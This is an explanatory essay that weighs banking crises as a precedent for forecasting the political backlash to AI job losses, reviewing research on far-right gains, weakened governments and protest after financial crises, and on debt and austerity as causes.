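# Forecasting the political backlash to AI job losses from the record of financial crises

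## What is being forecast, and why compare it with a financial crisis?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good deal of the writing, programming and clerical work that people do for a living. Some economists and political analysts have begun to ask how voters, parties and governments would respond if employers quickly replaced workers with these systems. Because this has not happened before, they look for similar shocks in the past. One candidate is the systemic banking crisis, in which many of a country's banks fail or need rescue at about the same time, as American banks did in the early 1930s and again in 2008. After such crises, voters in rich democracies have tended to move to the far right, governments have weakened and parliaments have become more fragmented. Forecasters who use the comparison want to know whether AI job losses would have similar political effects.

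### The terms

Backlash means organised political demands to punish, restrict or reverse a change. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Unpopularity, such as the negative views of AI held by 46% of American voters, is only a sign that backlash might find support. Both examples come from *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

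Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because machines or software do the work. The definition includes openings because a firm that stops recruiting juniors displaces people without dismissing anyone. Displacement can take decades. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan recalls that engineers could build automatic telephone exchanges in the 1920s, but the last human switchboard operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s.

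Exposure is the share of a job's or region's tasks that a technology or an import could take over. If software could do six of a translator's ten tasks, the job is 60% exposed. Exposure measures risk, and a high score need not lead to lost work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) illustrates this with a small model in which an analyst and a piece of software produce reports together. Output is Y = [0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A is the software, H is the analyst's time, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Ten units of each yield ten reports. If the software's efficiency doubles, output rises to about 13.3 reports when the software and analyst complement each other (ρ = −1) and to about 14.8 when the software can easily replace the analyst (ρ = 0.8).

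That gap has a larger effect on how much of the analyst's time the firm still needs. If customers want no more than ten reports, the same formula gives about 6.7 units of analyst time where the inputs are complements, and only 1.8 where they are close substitutes. If cheaper reports attract enough new customers, the firm may keep all ten units. The same improvement in the software can therefore displace nobody or remove four-fifths of the work. A further difficulty is that the six published projections of exposure that Steele and Cruz compared differ markedly.

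Populism sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and it can be left-wing or right-wing. The Spanish left-wing party Podemos campaigned against "la casta", a caste of politicians and bankers. The right-wing National Front in France attacked the elite and also blamed immigration. Polarisation is the movement of votes from the centre towards the extremes, or a growing distance between parties. In Greece the two main centre parties took about 77% of the vote in 2009 and about 32% in May 2012, because many of their supporters moved to the radical left and a smaller number moved to the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn.

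Fractionalisation is the probability that two members of parliament picked at random belong to different parties. It equals one minus the sum of the squares of each party's share of the seats. Two equal parties give 0.5 and five equal parties give 0.8. A parliament can fractionalise without polarising. If one of two equal centrist parties splits into equal halves, the figure rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 even though no voter has moved to an extreme.

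### Forecasting by precedent

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting a forecast with the record of similar past cases, before considering the particulars of the new one. A city estimating the cost of a new railway, for example, would look up how far the last fifty railways ran over budget before turning to its engineers' estimates. The same method works for politics. Forecasters choose a class of past events, measure what followed, and then ask whether the new case belongs to the class. To measure what followed banking crises, researchers need a baseline, so they compare elections after a crisis with elections in calmer years or after ordinary recessions.

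The main difficulty is deciding which past events to compare with AI job losses, because each kind of event leads to its own forecast. Mass job loss from AI would be a technological change, like the arrival of the power loom. It would also be a shock to particular occupations, like a surge of imports. If it came fast enough, it would be a sudden loss of income across a whole country, like a banking crisis.

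In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, compares AI with earlier technological change. Leicht's precedents are the Luddites, the English textile workers who rose against mechanisation in the early nineteenth century, and the industrial automation of the 1910s and 1920s, which Leicht connects with the New Deal. These precedents had large consequences, but they took a long time to appear. The British Labour party, which Leicht traces to the movement that grew out of the Luddite revolt, dates from 1900, almost ninety years after the revolt. By contrast, a forecaster who starts from banking crises will look for a reaction within an election or two.

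Researchers use banking crises partly for practical reasons. Crises begin abruptly, so researchers can date them and compare the elections before and after, whereas a technology that spreads over forty years has no such date. Nearly everyone feels a crisis, including people who keep their jobs, because house prices, savings and public budgets all suffer. The record is also long, and the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch have matched crises since 1870 with more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries. Leicht offers a reason to think that AI would affect people as widely as a crisis does. He expects the job losses to cut across regions and sectors, so that most people would know someone who had lost work. Earlier losses often fell on single places or industries that everyone else could ignore.

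An obvious objection is that banking crises shrink the economy, while AI should enlarge it. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, uses "jobless prosperity" to describe an economy that grows fast while many people lose work, which is unlike the aftermath of a bank collapse. But AI job losses and a financial crisis could still coincide. Rajan argues that if one AI company came close to a monopoly, governments would almost certainly cut into its profits, and he asks how the industry would then service its debts and whether a financial crisis would follow.

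One can warn of a backlash to AI job losses without comparing them to a financial crisis. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and he never mentions bank failures. He argues that people who lose their livelihoods will not take comfort from productivity statistics, even if the losses turn out to be brief. Leicht adds that "pro-jobs" messages are among the oldest and best-rehearsed that parties have. Neither estimates how many votes would move, in which direction, or for how long. The record of financial crises is appealing mainly because it contains numbers of that kind.

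### AI and jobs at the end of 2026

American statistics for late 2026 do not show mass displacement of workers. Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November, against a peak of 10% after the 2008 crisis. However, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed a net 6,000 jobs where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Economists disagreed about the release. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy near full employment has few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas saw a new normal in which growth relies more on productivity and less on hiring. Only Husby's reading fits naturally with AI displacement, though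 it could also hold without it.

Employers are dismissing few people, but hiring has weakened. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 1.6 million layoffs in September, or 1% of payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week pace on record.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and found that their employment fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the fall as 16%, while Steele and Cruz cite the team for declines of up to 13%. The 16% is relative to other workers, so a gap of that size could open even while employment was growing in both groups.

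AI could plausibly reduce junior employment without layoffs. Firms use junior posts to screen and train newcomers, and *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how a firm can cut these posts by freezing recruitment or not replacing people who leave. French contract records fit this account because young people in highly exposed jobs had fewer hirings and also fewer terminations. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger similarly found that junior employment fell in American firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed. Job losses of this kind produce no redundancy notices or factory closures for politicians to point to.

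It is less certain that AI caused the decline than that the decline happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises national studies from Denmark and the United States that detected no link between AI and overall employment. Bharat Chandar found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young workers first, even without AI.

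Steele and Cruz describe remote work as a rival explanation for the fall in entry-level employment, since it makes juniors more expensive to train and spread slightly before generative AI did. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler tested this on job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries and concluded that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. But the two are hard to separate, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can do (the correlation in Lambert and Schindler's data is 0.7). A study of nearly 22,000 firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs even found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years, mostly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz are sceptical of this result, reasonably, since the heaviest spenders were paying only about $33 a month per employee.

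Employers' own explanations are a weaker guide. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. Companies blamed AI for 121,401 cuts from January to October (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*) and for 28% of the 75,321 cuts in November (Inland News Today 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). Together these make roughly 142,000 cuts, about a fifth of the year's total. However, cuts for all reasons were down 41% on the year before (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*).

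The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives a record 38,579 for May and 1,265 for October, and November's figure was around 21,000. These swings probably reflect a handful of large announcements, and what executives choose to say in them, more than the pace at which software takes over work. The count could be too low, since it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, or too high, since it relies on employers' explanations and some researchers suspect that chief executives blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway. Even at face value, 142,000 cuts in eleven months is about 13,000 a month, under 1% of ordinary American layoffs. Goldman Sachs economists, whose model allows for more than announced layoffs, put the net drag on employment in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as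 of June. They also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has run 319,000 above trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

In their outlook for 2027, published in November 2026, Goldman's economists accept that the feared "AI-driven layoff wave" did not come. They expect another year of low hiring and low firing before displacement has "a larger impact in subsequent years". They expect this delay because they forecast no recession in 2027, and the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", doubt that the wave is coming at all. Narayanan expects the work of checking and supervising to grow as the core tasks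 shrink. If Goldman is right that displacement happens in recessions, banking crises become a better comparison, because voters would experience AI job losses during a downturn.

### If displacement is rapid

The forecast is therefore about how voters and politicians would respond if AI displaced workers rapidly, and it leaves open whether that will happen. A reader who thinks rapid displacement unlikely can still accept the forecast, and expecting displacement next year doesn't commit anyone to the view that financial crises are a useful precedent.

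The last big American banking crisis provides a benchmark for "rapid" job loss. Between the start of 2008 and early 2010, the United States lost about 8.7 million payroll jobs, some 6% of the total. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition. If that took fifteen years, ordinary turnover would absorb much of the displacement, since American employers make more than five million hires a month. If 9% were displaced within two or three years, the losses would exceed those of 2008 to 2010. Banking crises are a precedent for displacement at that speed, but a poor one for the gradual decline in junior posts that the studies of young workers describe.

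## How did politics change after past financial crises?

Far-right parties increase their vote share by about 30% after a financial crisis, according to the working paper *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which gives the most complete answer. It covers 827 parliamentary elections and 103 systemic banking crises between 1870 and 2014 in 20 countries, sixteen in western Europe plus the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The journal version (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) reports the same main result, but the detailed estimates are in the working paper.

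### What counts as a crisis, and as far right

Funke and colleagues define a banking crisis as bank runs, or heavy defaults and losses of capital, that end in government intervention, bankruptcies or forced mergers. A stock-market crash or currency collapse alone does not qualify. They call a recession financial if a banking crisis began within two years of the peak in output per head, and normal otherwise. Because financial recessions tend to be deeper, the study also separates out the worst normal recessions as non-financial disasters. In these, output per head fell faster than in the average financial recession, that is, by more than 3.35% a year before the Second World War or 2.55% a year after it. In the average disaster, it fell by 5.8% a year.

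Between the wars, the far-right category consists mostly of parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, such as the Nazis. For later decades it also includes the populist "New Right", such as the UK Independence Party and the Dutch Party for Freedom, which compete within democracy but campaign on nationalism and, often, against the European Union. The results for governments and parliaments go back to 1870, but sources before 1919 were too thin to classify parties, so the far-right results cover only 1919 to 2014.

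### The far right gained and the far left did not

In the simplest comparison, the far right's average share of the vote rose from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after it. The far left's share did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Far-right parties might have grown even without a crisis, so Funke and colleagues ran a regression that compares post-crisis years with all other years in the same country, holding economic growth and inflation constant. They estimate that the far right's vote share is 4.9 percentage points higher after a crisis, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 9.5 points. For elections since 1950, the estimate is smaller but more precise, at 3.8 points with an interval of about 1.6 to 5.9. The interwar estimate of 4.5 points is too noisy to distinguish from zero and depends a good deal on Germany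 and Italy. For the far left, the estimated post-crisis change is a fall of 1.2 points over the whole period and a rise of 0.4 since 1950, and neither differs reliably from zero.

The rise in far-right votes after financial crises still appears when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis are excluded, and when the regression controls for turnout, the size of the electorate and the voting system. Smaller regional crises show the same pattern. Norway's Progress Party won 3.7% of the vote in 1985 and 13% in 1989, with a banking crisis between the two elections. In Sweden, right-wing populists went from under 1% in 1988 to 6.8% in 1991. But outcomes varied widely around the average. The regression accounts for only about 3% of the variation in far-right votes over the whole period, and under 6% since 1950, so most of the change in these parties' support has had other causes.

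### The path from year to year

To trace how the effect builds up, Funke and colleagues use a method called local projections. It consists of a separate regression for each year after a recession begins. For a horizon of h years, the regression is:

y(t+h) − y(t) = a + θ_F·F + θ_N·N + controls + error

Here y is 100 times the natural logarithm of the far-right vote share, t is the year output peaked, and a is a constant for each country. F equals 1 if a financial recession starts in year t and 0 otherwise, and N is defined the same way for normal recessions. The controls are growth and inflation at the peak and in the year before. θ_F is the extra change in the far-right vote h years after a financial recession starts, and its five values, one for each horizon, make up the path. In a second version, N equals 1 only for non-financial disasters.

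The results are in log points, which are close to percentages when small. These are the estimates for 1919 to 2014:

| Years after the peak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial recession | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |
| Normal recession | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Non-financial disaster | −0.7 | −1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 11.6 |

The far-right vote rises every year after a financial recession. After a normal recession it rises slightly and then levels off, and after a disaster it hardly changes until the fifth year.

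Part of the steady climb comes from the timing of elections. The vote share in any year is the share from the most recent election, so a country that does not vote until year four contributes no change for the first three years. Even if voters turned to the far right as soon as the banks failed, the average would take four or five years to show it in full, so the climb is not evidence that anger keeps growing.

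The year-five figure of 32.8 log points is a rise of about 39%. A party starting at 6% of the vote would gain about 2.3 percentage points, roughly half the 4.9 points in the earlier regression. The two methods weight cases differently. On a log scale, a jump from 2% to 4% counts the same as one from 20% to 40%, whereas a regression in percentage points gives far more weight to the Nazi and Fascist landslides. The conversion is also uncertain because all 20 countries stay in the calculation, including those with no far-right vote, and zero has no logarithm. The working paper does not explain how its calculations deal with this. The estimated gain is therefore about two or about five percentage points, depending on the method.

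### Governments, parliaments and street protests

Before the Second World War, banking crises did not reliably change how strong governments were or how many parties sat in parliament, but since 1950 they have. In the post-war regressions, the governing parties' vote share is 4.4 points lower after a crisis, against an average of about 50%, and the opposition's is 3.5 points higher. Fractionalisation rises by 0.06, and parliament gains 1.1 parties on average. In Spain, for example, the two main parties' combined vote share fell from 83.8% in 2008 to 73.4% in 2011.

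The measure of government support counts whichever parties are in office after the crisis, so its decline means that new governments also held office with fewer votes, not just that voters replaced the old ones. The decline was largest in the second year of the recession, at about 9 log points. By the fifth year it had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013; journal version 2014) also found, using different data, that governments weaken after crises. It covered 70 rich and poor countries between 1975 and 2010 and compared the five years before each crisis with the five years after, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each year. After banking crises, the government's vote share fell by 6.8 points and the opposition's rose by 7.8. Fractionalisation rose by 0.07, almost exactly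 the post-war figure that Funke and colleagues found. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share many rich-country crises, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the weakening of governments is a product of one team's dates or definitions.

Funke and colleagues also tested whether weak governments had more trouble staying in office. In post-crisis periods since 1950, governments with a vote share 14.5 points lower had about one more major government crisis every three years. This is a correlation based on 106 country-years and does not establish cause.

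Protest also rose after financial crises. In data for 1919 to 2012 from a long-running archive of political events, the combined number of general strikes, violent riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to just under 3 a year after it. Demonstrations nearly tripled, riots doubled and general strikes rose by at least a third.

The raw counts probably overstate the effect, because protest varies greatly from decade to decade for unrelated reasons. Measured against its own trend, protest still increased after financial crises over the whole period, but since 1950 the combined total was no longer significantly higher. Demonstrations rose both between the wars and after 1950, while riots rose only between the wars. The year-by-year estimates look stronger. Four years into a post-war financial recession, protest was about 29% above trend, whereas after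 normal recessions it was at trend.

### How long it lasted

Funke and colleagues extended the projections to ten years. The far right's gain peaks at 30% to 40% in the fifth year, is no longer significantly different from zero after the eighth, and shrinks to about 20% or less by the tenth. Government support and fractionalisation also return to about where they began, and only the number of parties takes the full decade to settle. In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, a summary for a wider audience, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) call it "comforting news" that the upheaval is mostly temporary.

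The evidence that the effect fades is weaker than this suggests. An effect may lose statistical significance without falling to zero, and a central estimate near 20% in year ten would mean that more than half of the peak gain remained. The post-war estimates for years eight to ten also come from only twelve of the 27 financial recessions since 1950 in the paper's list. The other 15 began in 2007 or 2008, and the data stop in 2014, so they can contribute only to the estimates for earlier years.

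The older cases did not all end the same way. Sweden's New Democracy, the main beneficiary in 1991, lost all its seats at the next election. In Switzerland, which had a banking crisis in 1991, the Swiss People's Party rose from about 11% in the 1980s to 15% in 1995 and 22.5% in 1999. The three economists later wrote a follow-up on the 2008 crisis, published by History News Network as *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*. That title seems at odds with the idea that the political shock fades in ten years.

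### Are banking crises different from other slumps?

Funke and colleagues conclude that financial crises move voters to the far right more than other slumps do. They suggest reasons, such as anger at bank bailouts, but don't test them. The conclusion matters more to a forecaster than almost any other in the literature. If any deep slump has this effect, job losses of many kinds might too, but if only financial crises do, the precedent applies much more narrowly.

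In data since 1950, the far-right vote is up 36 log points five years after a financial recession, compared with 9 after an ordinary one. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. In the first three years, the gap is too small, given the noise, to distinguish the two kinds of recession with confidence.

In the 1920s and 1930s, voters moved to the far right after slumps in general, not just financial ones. After five years, financial recessions had raised the far-right vote by 38 log points, non-financial disasters by 26 and normal recessions by 22, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

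*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. It tested whether economic growth or contraction, rather than banking crises as such, predicted votes for fascist and other extreme right-wing parties that rejected the political system. After controlling for other influences, it found that one or two bad years made no reliable difference. But the worse growth had been over the previous three years or more, the more votes these parties won.

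The effect is modest. In countries that had fascist parties, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth went with a rise of 1.75 points in the fascist vote. In Germany, the economic collapse between 1928 and 1932 would account for an increase of 4.7 points. The actual increase was 40 points, or 19 if two nationalist parties are counted as extreme from the start. Economic decline alone therefore explains only a fraction of the German increase, though the estimate rises to 7.8 points if the effect is allowed to be stronger in countries that were not democracies before 1914.

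The rise in the fascist vote after 1929 depended heavily on a country's political history. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, it rose by less than 1.5 percentage points and had almost no link to economic growth. It rose by more than 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, even leaving Germany out, and by 2.5 in the others. Fascist parties that already had seats in parliament gained 7.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 for those without seats. The Communist vote had no link to growth, even though the Depression looked to many people like the failure of capitalism. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this partly to the Communists' strategy, from 1928, of treating social democrats as the main enemy and refusing to form coalitions with them.

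The two studies overlap, because Funke and colleagues took most of their interwar party labels from an earlier version of this work. Still, the lesson about duration is useful. A long decline is more dangerous than a sharp shock that passes quickly, which societies can absorb. Slow recovery may explain some of the political effect of financial recessions.

For the years since 1950, the comparison between financial recessions and equally deep non-financial disasters is inconclusive. In the second year, the far-right vote is up by 23 log points after a financial recession and slightly down after a non-financial disaster, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. By the fifth year, the estimate for disasters rises to 29 log points, close to the 36 for financial recessions. But the standard error of the disaster estimate is about 25, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall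 of 20 to a rise of nearly 80.

The list of disasters helps to explain the leap. It has only 19 entries since 1950. Two of them, Denmark in 1953 and 1981, are not in the working paper's own list of Danish recessions and may be copying errors, since they match the Canadian dates. Four more are American or Canadian, and the researchers identified no successful far-right party in either country.

The remaining disasters include Japan's, from 2007, and Finland's, from 2008. Funke and colleagues classify both as non-financial because the domestic banks did not fail, though both slumps were part of the worldwide crisis. The Japan Restoration Party, the only Japanese party on their far-right list, first stood in a general election in 2012, five years after the peak, and took about a fifth of the proportional vote. That rise from nothing is very large on a log scale, and with so few cases it probably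 accounts for most of the jump in year five. In Finland, the True Finns rose from 4.1% in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011. Funke and colleagues cite both countries as examples of far-right gains after the 2008 crisis, but count them in the non-financial group in their statistics.

Moving Japan and Finland into the financial group would widen the gap between financial crises and other disasters, which supports the claim that financial crises are special. But neither country had a banking collapse of its own, and their voters moved to the far right during a slump that came from abroad, which weakens that claim. This second reading probably matters for forecasting the backlash to AI, because it means voters can move to the far right without local banks failing.

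Support for governments differs more clearly between the two kinds of slump. Three years into a post-war disaster, support for the governing parties was up by 9 log points, whereas in financial recessions it was down by 7. The difference had disappeared by year five. Funke and colleagues describe the rise after disasters as people rallying behind the government. Mian and colleagues found a similar rise of about 10 points, in one version of their estimates, after terrorist attacks that killed at least 50 people, but they warn that such attacks are rare and the estimates imprecise.

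The best evidence that bank failures affect politics in their own right comes from Germany's banking crisis of 1931. *Financial crises and political radicalization* studies that crisis using records of bank branches and of the firms each bank served. The Nazi vote rose more in places that depended more heavily on the bank at the centre of the collapse, and the rise was larger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism. Differences between countries cannot explain the result, because every place had the same government, the same electoral system and the same defeat in 1918. However, the study covers only one country at an exceptional moment.

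### What a count of parties leaves out

The finding that the far left did not gain depends partly on how parties are classified. Funke and colleagues count Italy's Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party that won 25.5% of the vote in 2013, as far left, along with Sinn Féin and the Green Party of England and Wales. Many political scientists would call Five Star neither left nor right, but removing it would lower the far left's post-crisis average and, if anything, widen its gap with the far right. The cut-off date, by contrast, lowers the far left's measured support. The last Spanish election in the data was in 2011, before the founding of Podemos, a left-wing party that grew directly out of the crisis.

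The data have a bigger gap for the United States. They include no successful far-right or far-left American parties, so the American far-right vote is recorded as zero in every year and the 2008 crisis could not have changed it. Changes within the Republican and Democratic parties do not appear, including the rise of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that helped elect many Republicans to Congress in 2010. The average effect for the 20 countries therefore includes an American zero that reflects the two-party system more than the mood of American voters.

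Mian and colleagues used about 250,000 interviews from 60 countries in which people placed themselves on a scale from left to right. After banking crises, the share at both ends of the scale grew. In rich countries' elections, by contrast, only the far right gained. The survey includes many poorer countries, and people whose opinions move left may still vote for a mainstream party.

Parties did not clearly move further apart after banking crises. In a simple comparison, the ideological distance between the government and the main parties rose by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. After accounting for differences between countries and years, the rise was 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

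Their evidence for the United States is slight. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who called themselves conservative on economic matters rose from 40% in May 2007 to 46% in May 2012, while the share of economic liberals rose from 18% to 20%. A long-running election survey showed a negligible average shift towards the extremes over earlier American crises. Once they removed the long upward trend in polarisation, voting in Congress was somewhat more polarised after banking crises than before, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

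## Why did banking crises radicalise voters more than other recessions?

Economists have offered five main explanations. Voters may blame bankers and politicians for a crash that looks avoidable. Debtors may turn against the banks that demand repayment, governments may cut spending, people may lose trust in institutions, and extremists may find a scapegoat. A forecast for AI job losses depends on which of these mattered most. If voters were angry about bank failures and loans they couldn't repay, job losses without a bank failure might not cause the same backlash. But almost any deep shock could lead to spending cuts or a loss of trust, so AI job losses might cause a similar backlash if those were the main reasons.

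### Blame

Funke and colleagues suggest that voters regard some recessions as "excusable". When a war or a jump in oil prices shrinks the economy, ministers can plausibly say they did not cause it. A banking crash looks more like the result of lax regulation and favours to financiers, so voters conclude that somebody could have prevented it. Bailouts make this worse because the government spends public money on the banks while other people bear their own losses.

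The evidence for this explanation is indirect. If voters excuse non-financial disasters, they should protest less after them, and they do. Four years into the non-financial disasters since 1950, protest was only about 4% above trend, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas it had risen sharply after financial recessions. Jeffrey Chwieroth and Andrew Walter found that governments are more likely to lose power after a banking crisis today than they were in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They think the Great Depression and the Second World War taught citizens to expect governments to manage the economy, which would explain why banking crises have reliably weakened governments only since 1950.

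However, blame explains the fall of governments better than the rise of the far right, because voters angry with the government can vote for the main opposition party. Finland and Japan also fit this explanation poorly. Many voters there moved to the far right after slumps that came from abroad, for which they should have excused their governments if blame were the cause.

### Debt

A loan contract leaves the borrower with almost all the risk, because the borrower still owes the same sum if incomes or house prices collapse. Borrowers then want relief and lenders want full repayment. Lenders usually have more influence because they are fewer and find it easier to organise. Mainstream parties hesitate to help borrowers at the expense of banks and savers, which gives an outsider party the chance to take up the borrowers' cause.

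The best evidence comes from Hungary, where Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, studied households that had borrowed in foreign currency. From 2000 the Hungarian government subsidised mortgages in the national currency, the forint. In 2004 it cut the subsidy, and foreign banks began to offer cheaper loans in Swiss francs. Whether a household owed forints or francs therefore depended largely on when it had borrowed. By September 2008 about two-thirds of household debt was in foreign currency, nearly all of it in francs. The forint then depreciated by 23% against the franc before the election of April 2010, so families who earned forints but had borrowed in francs owed much more than they had expected.

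The far right's vote share rose from 2.2% in 2006 to 16.7% in 2010. Almost all of it went to Jobbik, a party that had set up a paramilitary wing. To find out how much of the rise came from debt, Gyöngyösi and Verner compared 3,475 postal areas whose households owed similar amounts relative to their incomes, but in different currencies. They followed each area through the elections of 1998 to 2010 and controlled for education, income, unemployment and anything that affected a whole county in a given election.

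They estimate that the far right gained 4.4 percentage points more where all housing loans were in foreign currency than where none were. The average share was 63%, so foreign-currency debt accounts for about 2.8 points of the 14-point rise, or a fifth of it (some 142,000 votes). The International Economic Association's *Featured economist, June 2024* (2024), which describes the same research, gives a figure of about 25%.

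Before the crisis, the far right did about equally well in areas with many and few foreign-currency loans. In 2010 it won 19.4% of the vote in the quarter of areas with the most such loans and 13.7% in the quarter with the fewest. This gap supports the claim that the debt shock moved votes, but the shock leaves much of the rise unexplained, because the far right gained about 11 points even in the areas with the fewest loans.

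A survey of 1,833 Hungarians two months before the election found the same pattern among individuals. People with a foreign-currency loan were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely than others to say they would vote for the far right, compared with an average of about 12%. People who had borrowed only in forints did not reliably differ from people without loans.

The study's comparison of the two groups of borrowers shows that financial distress alone did not radicalise people. Many forint borrowers also defaulted during the slump, but they punished the government in the ordinary way. The centre-right opposition gained votes where defaults on forint loans rose, while the far right gained where defaults on foreign-currency loans rose.

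Gyöngyösi and Verner attribute the difference to what the parties offered. The Socialist government had rescued banks and accepted an unpopular loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but it passed no law to help foreign-currency borrowers. Its manifesto mentioned them once, vaguely, and that of Fidesz, the main opposition party, did not mention them at all. Jobbik's manifesto raised the subject seven times and promised to halt evictions for a year and refinance the loans in forints at low interest. According to a summary by the Frankfurt research institute SAFE (2022), far-right members of parliament blamed international banks, the IMF and the established parties for the borrowers' distress. The Hungarian case therefore also lends some support to the blame explanation, although the votes went to a party that promised relief as well.

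Gyöngyösi and Verner checked several other explanations. Debt does not seem to have simply made people distrust the political system. That should have helped a new green party that campaigned against corrupt elites, but the party did worse in areas with more foreign-currency loans, and the number of blank ballots did not rise. Areas with more of these loans also had no far-right tradition, judging by the 1939 election, and were slightly less hostile than others to the European Union's migrant quotas in a 2016 referendum. The referendum is weak evidence, because it took place six years after the 2010 election and nobody had measured the same attitude before the crisis.

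There is less evidence outside Hungary, but it points the same way. John Ahlquist and colleagues, whom Gyöngyösi and Verner cite, surveyed borrowers in Poland and found that those struggling with foreign-currency loans were more likely to support a populist right-wing party that promised them generous terms.

Relief came late in Hungary and did not undo the shift to the far right. In 2011 the Fidesz government let borrowers repay at a favourable exchange rate, but only if they repaid the whole loan at once, which mainly helped the better-off. In late 2014 it converted the remaining mortgages into forints at the market rate, after the forint had lost more of its value. The far right won about 20% of the vote in both 2014 and 2018, and its extra support in areas with more foreign-currency loans lasted through both elections.

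### Austerity

Banking crises usually leave governments with large deficits, because tax revenue falls and rescuing banks costs money. Many governments respond with austerity, cutting public spending or raising taxes. Austerity hurts people who depend on public services, sometimes years after the crash, and voters can easily see which politicians are responsible.

Britain's coalition government began to cut welfare in 2010. Fetzer (2018), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, tested whether the cuts increased support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. Local districts' spending per person fell by 23% in real terms between 2010 and 2015, and the poorest areas generally lost the most. In a later summary with the same title, Fetzer gives the estimated loss from the welfare reforms as £914 a year per working-age adult in Blackpool, a poor seaside town,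 and £177 in the City of London.

Fetzer compared how UKIP's vote changed after the cuts in districts that lost more and districts that lost less. He estimates that in a district with an average loss, the cuts raised UKIP's share by 3.6 points in the 2014 European election and by 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum. This gap suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the kind of election.

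Districts that lost the most money were also poorer and had lost more industry, so they might have turned to UKIP even without the cuts. Fetzer therefore also used a survey that follows the same people in about 40,000 households. One reform, which critics called the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit for tenants in social housing who had a spare bedroom. After it began, these tenants moved towards UKIP, and some fell behind with the rent. People who lost benefits also became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them. The survey is better evidence than the comparison of districts because it compares the same people before and after the cuts.

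The link to Brexit is less secure. In *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit*, Fetzer (2019) attributes 6 to 11 points of the 52% vote for Leave to austerity. Even a 6-point drop in the Leave vote would have reversed the result. But he derives these estimates from UKIP's gains and the close relationship between UKIP support and the Leave vote, so they depend on that relationship holding for people whom the cuts had pushed towards UKIP. He also became more cautious in his wording, describing exposure to austerity as "strongly and causally associated" with UKIP's rise in the 2018 draft but writing of "a significant association" in the published version, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019).

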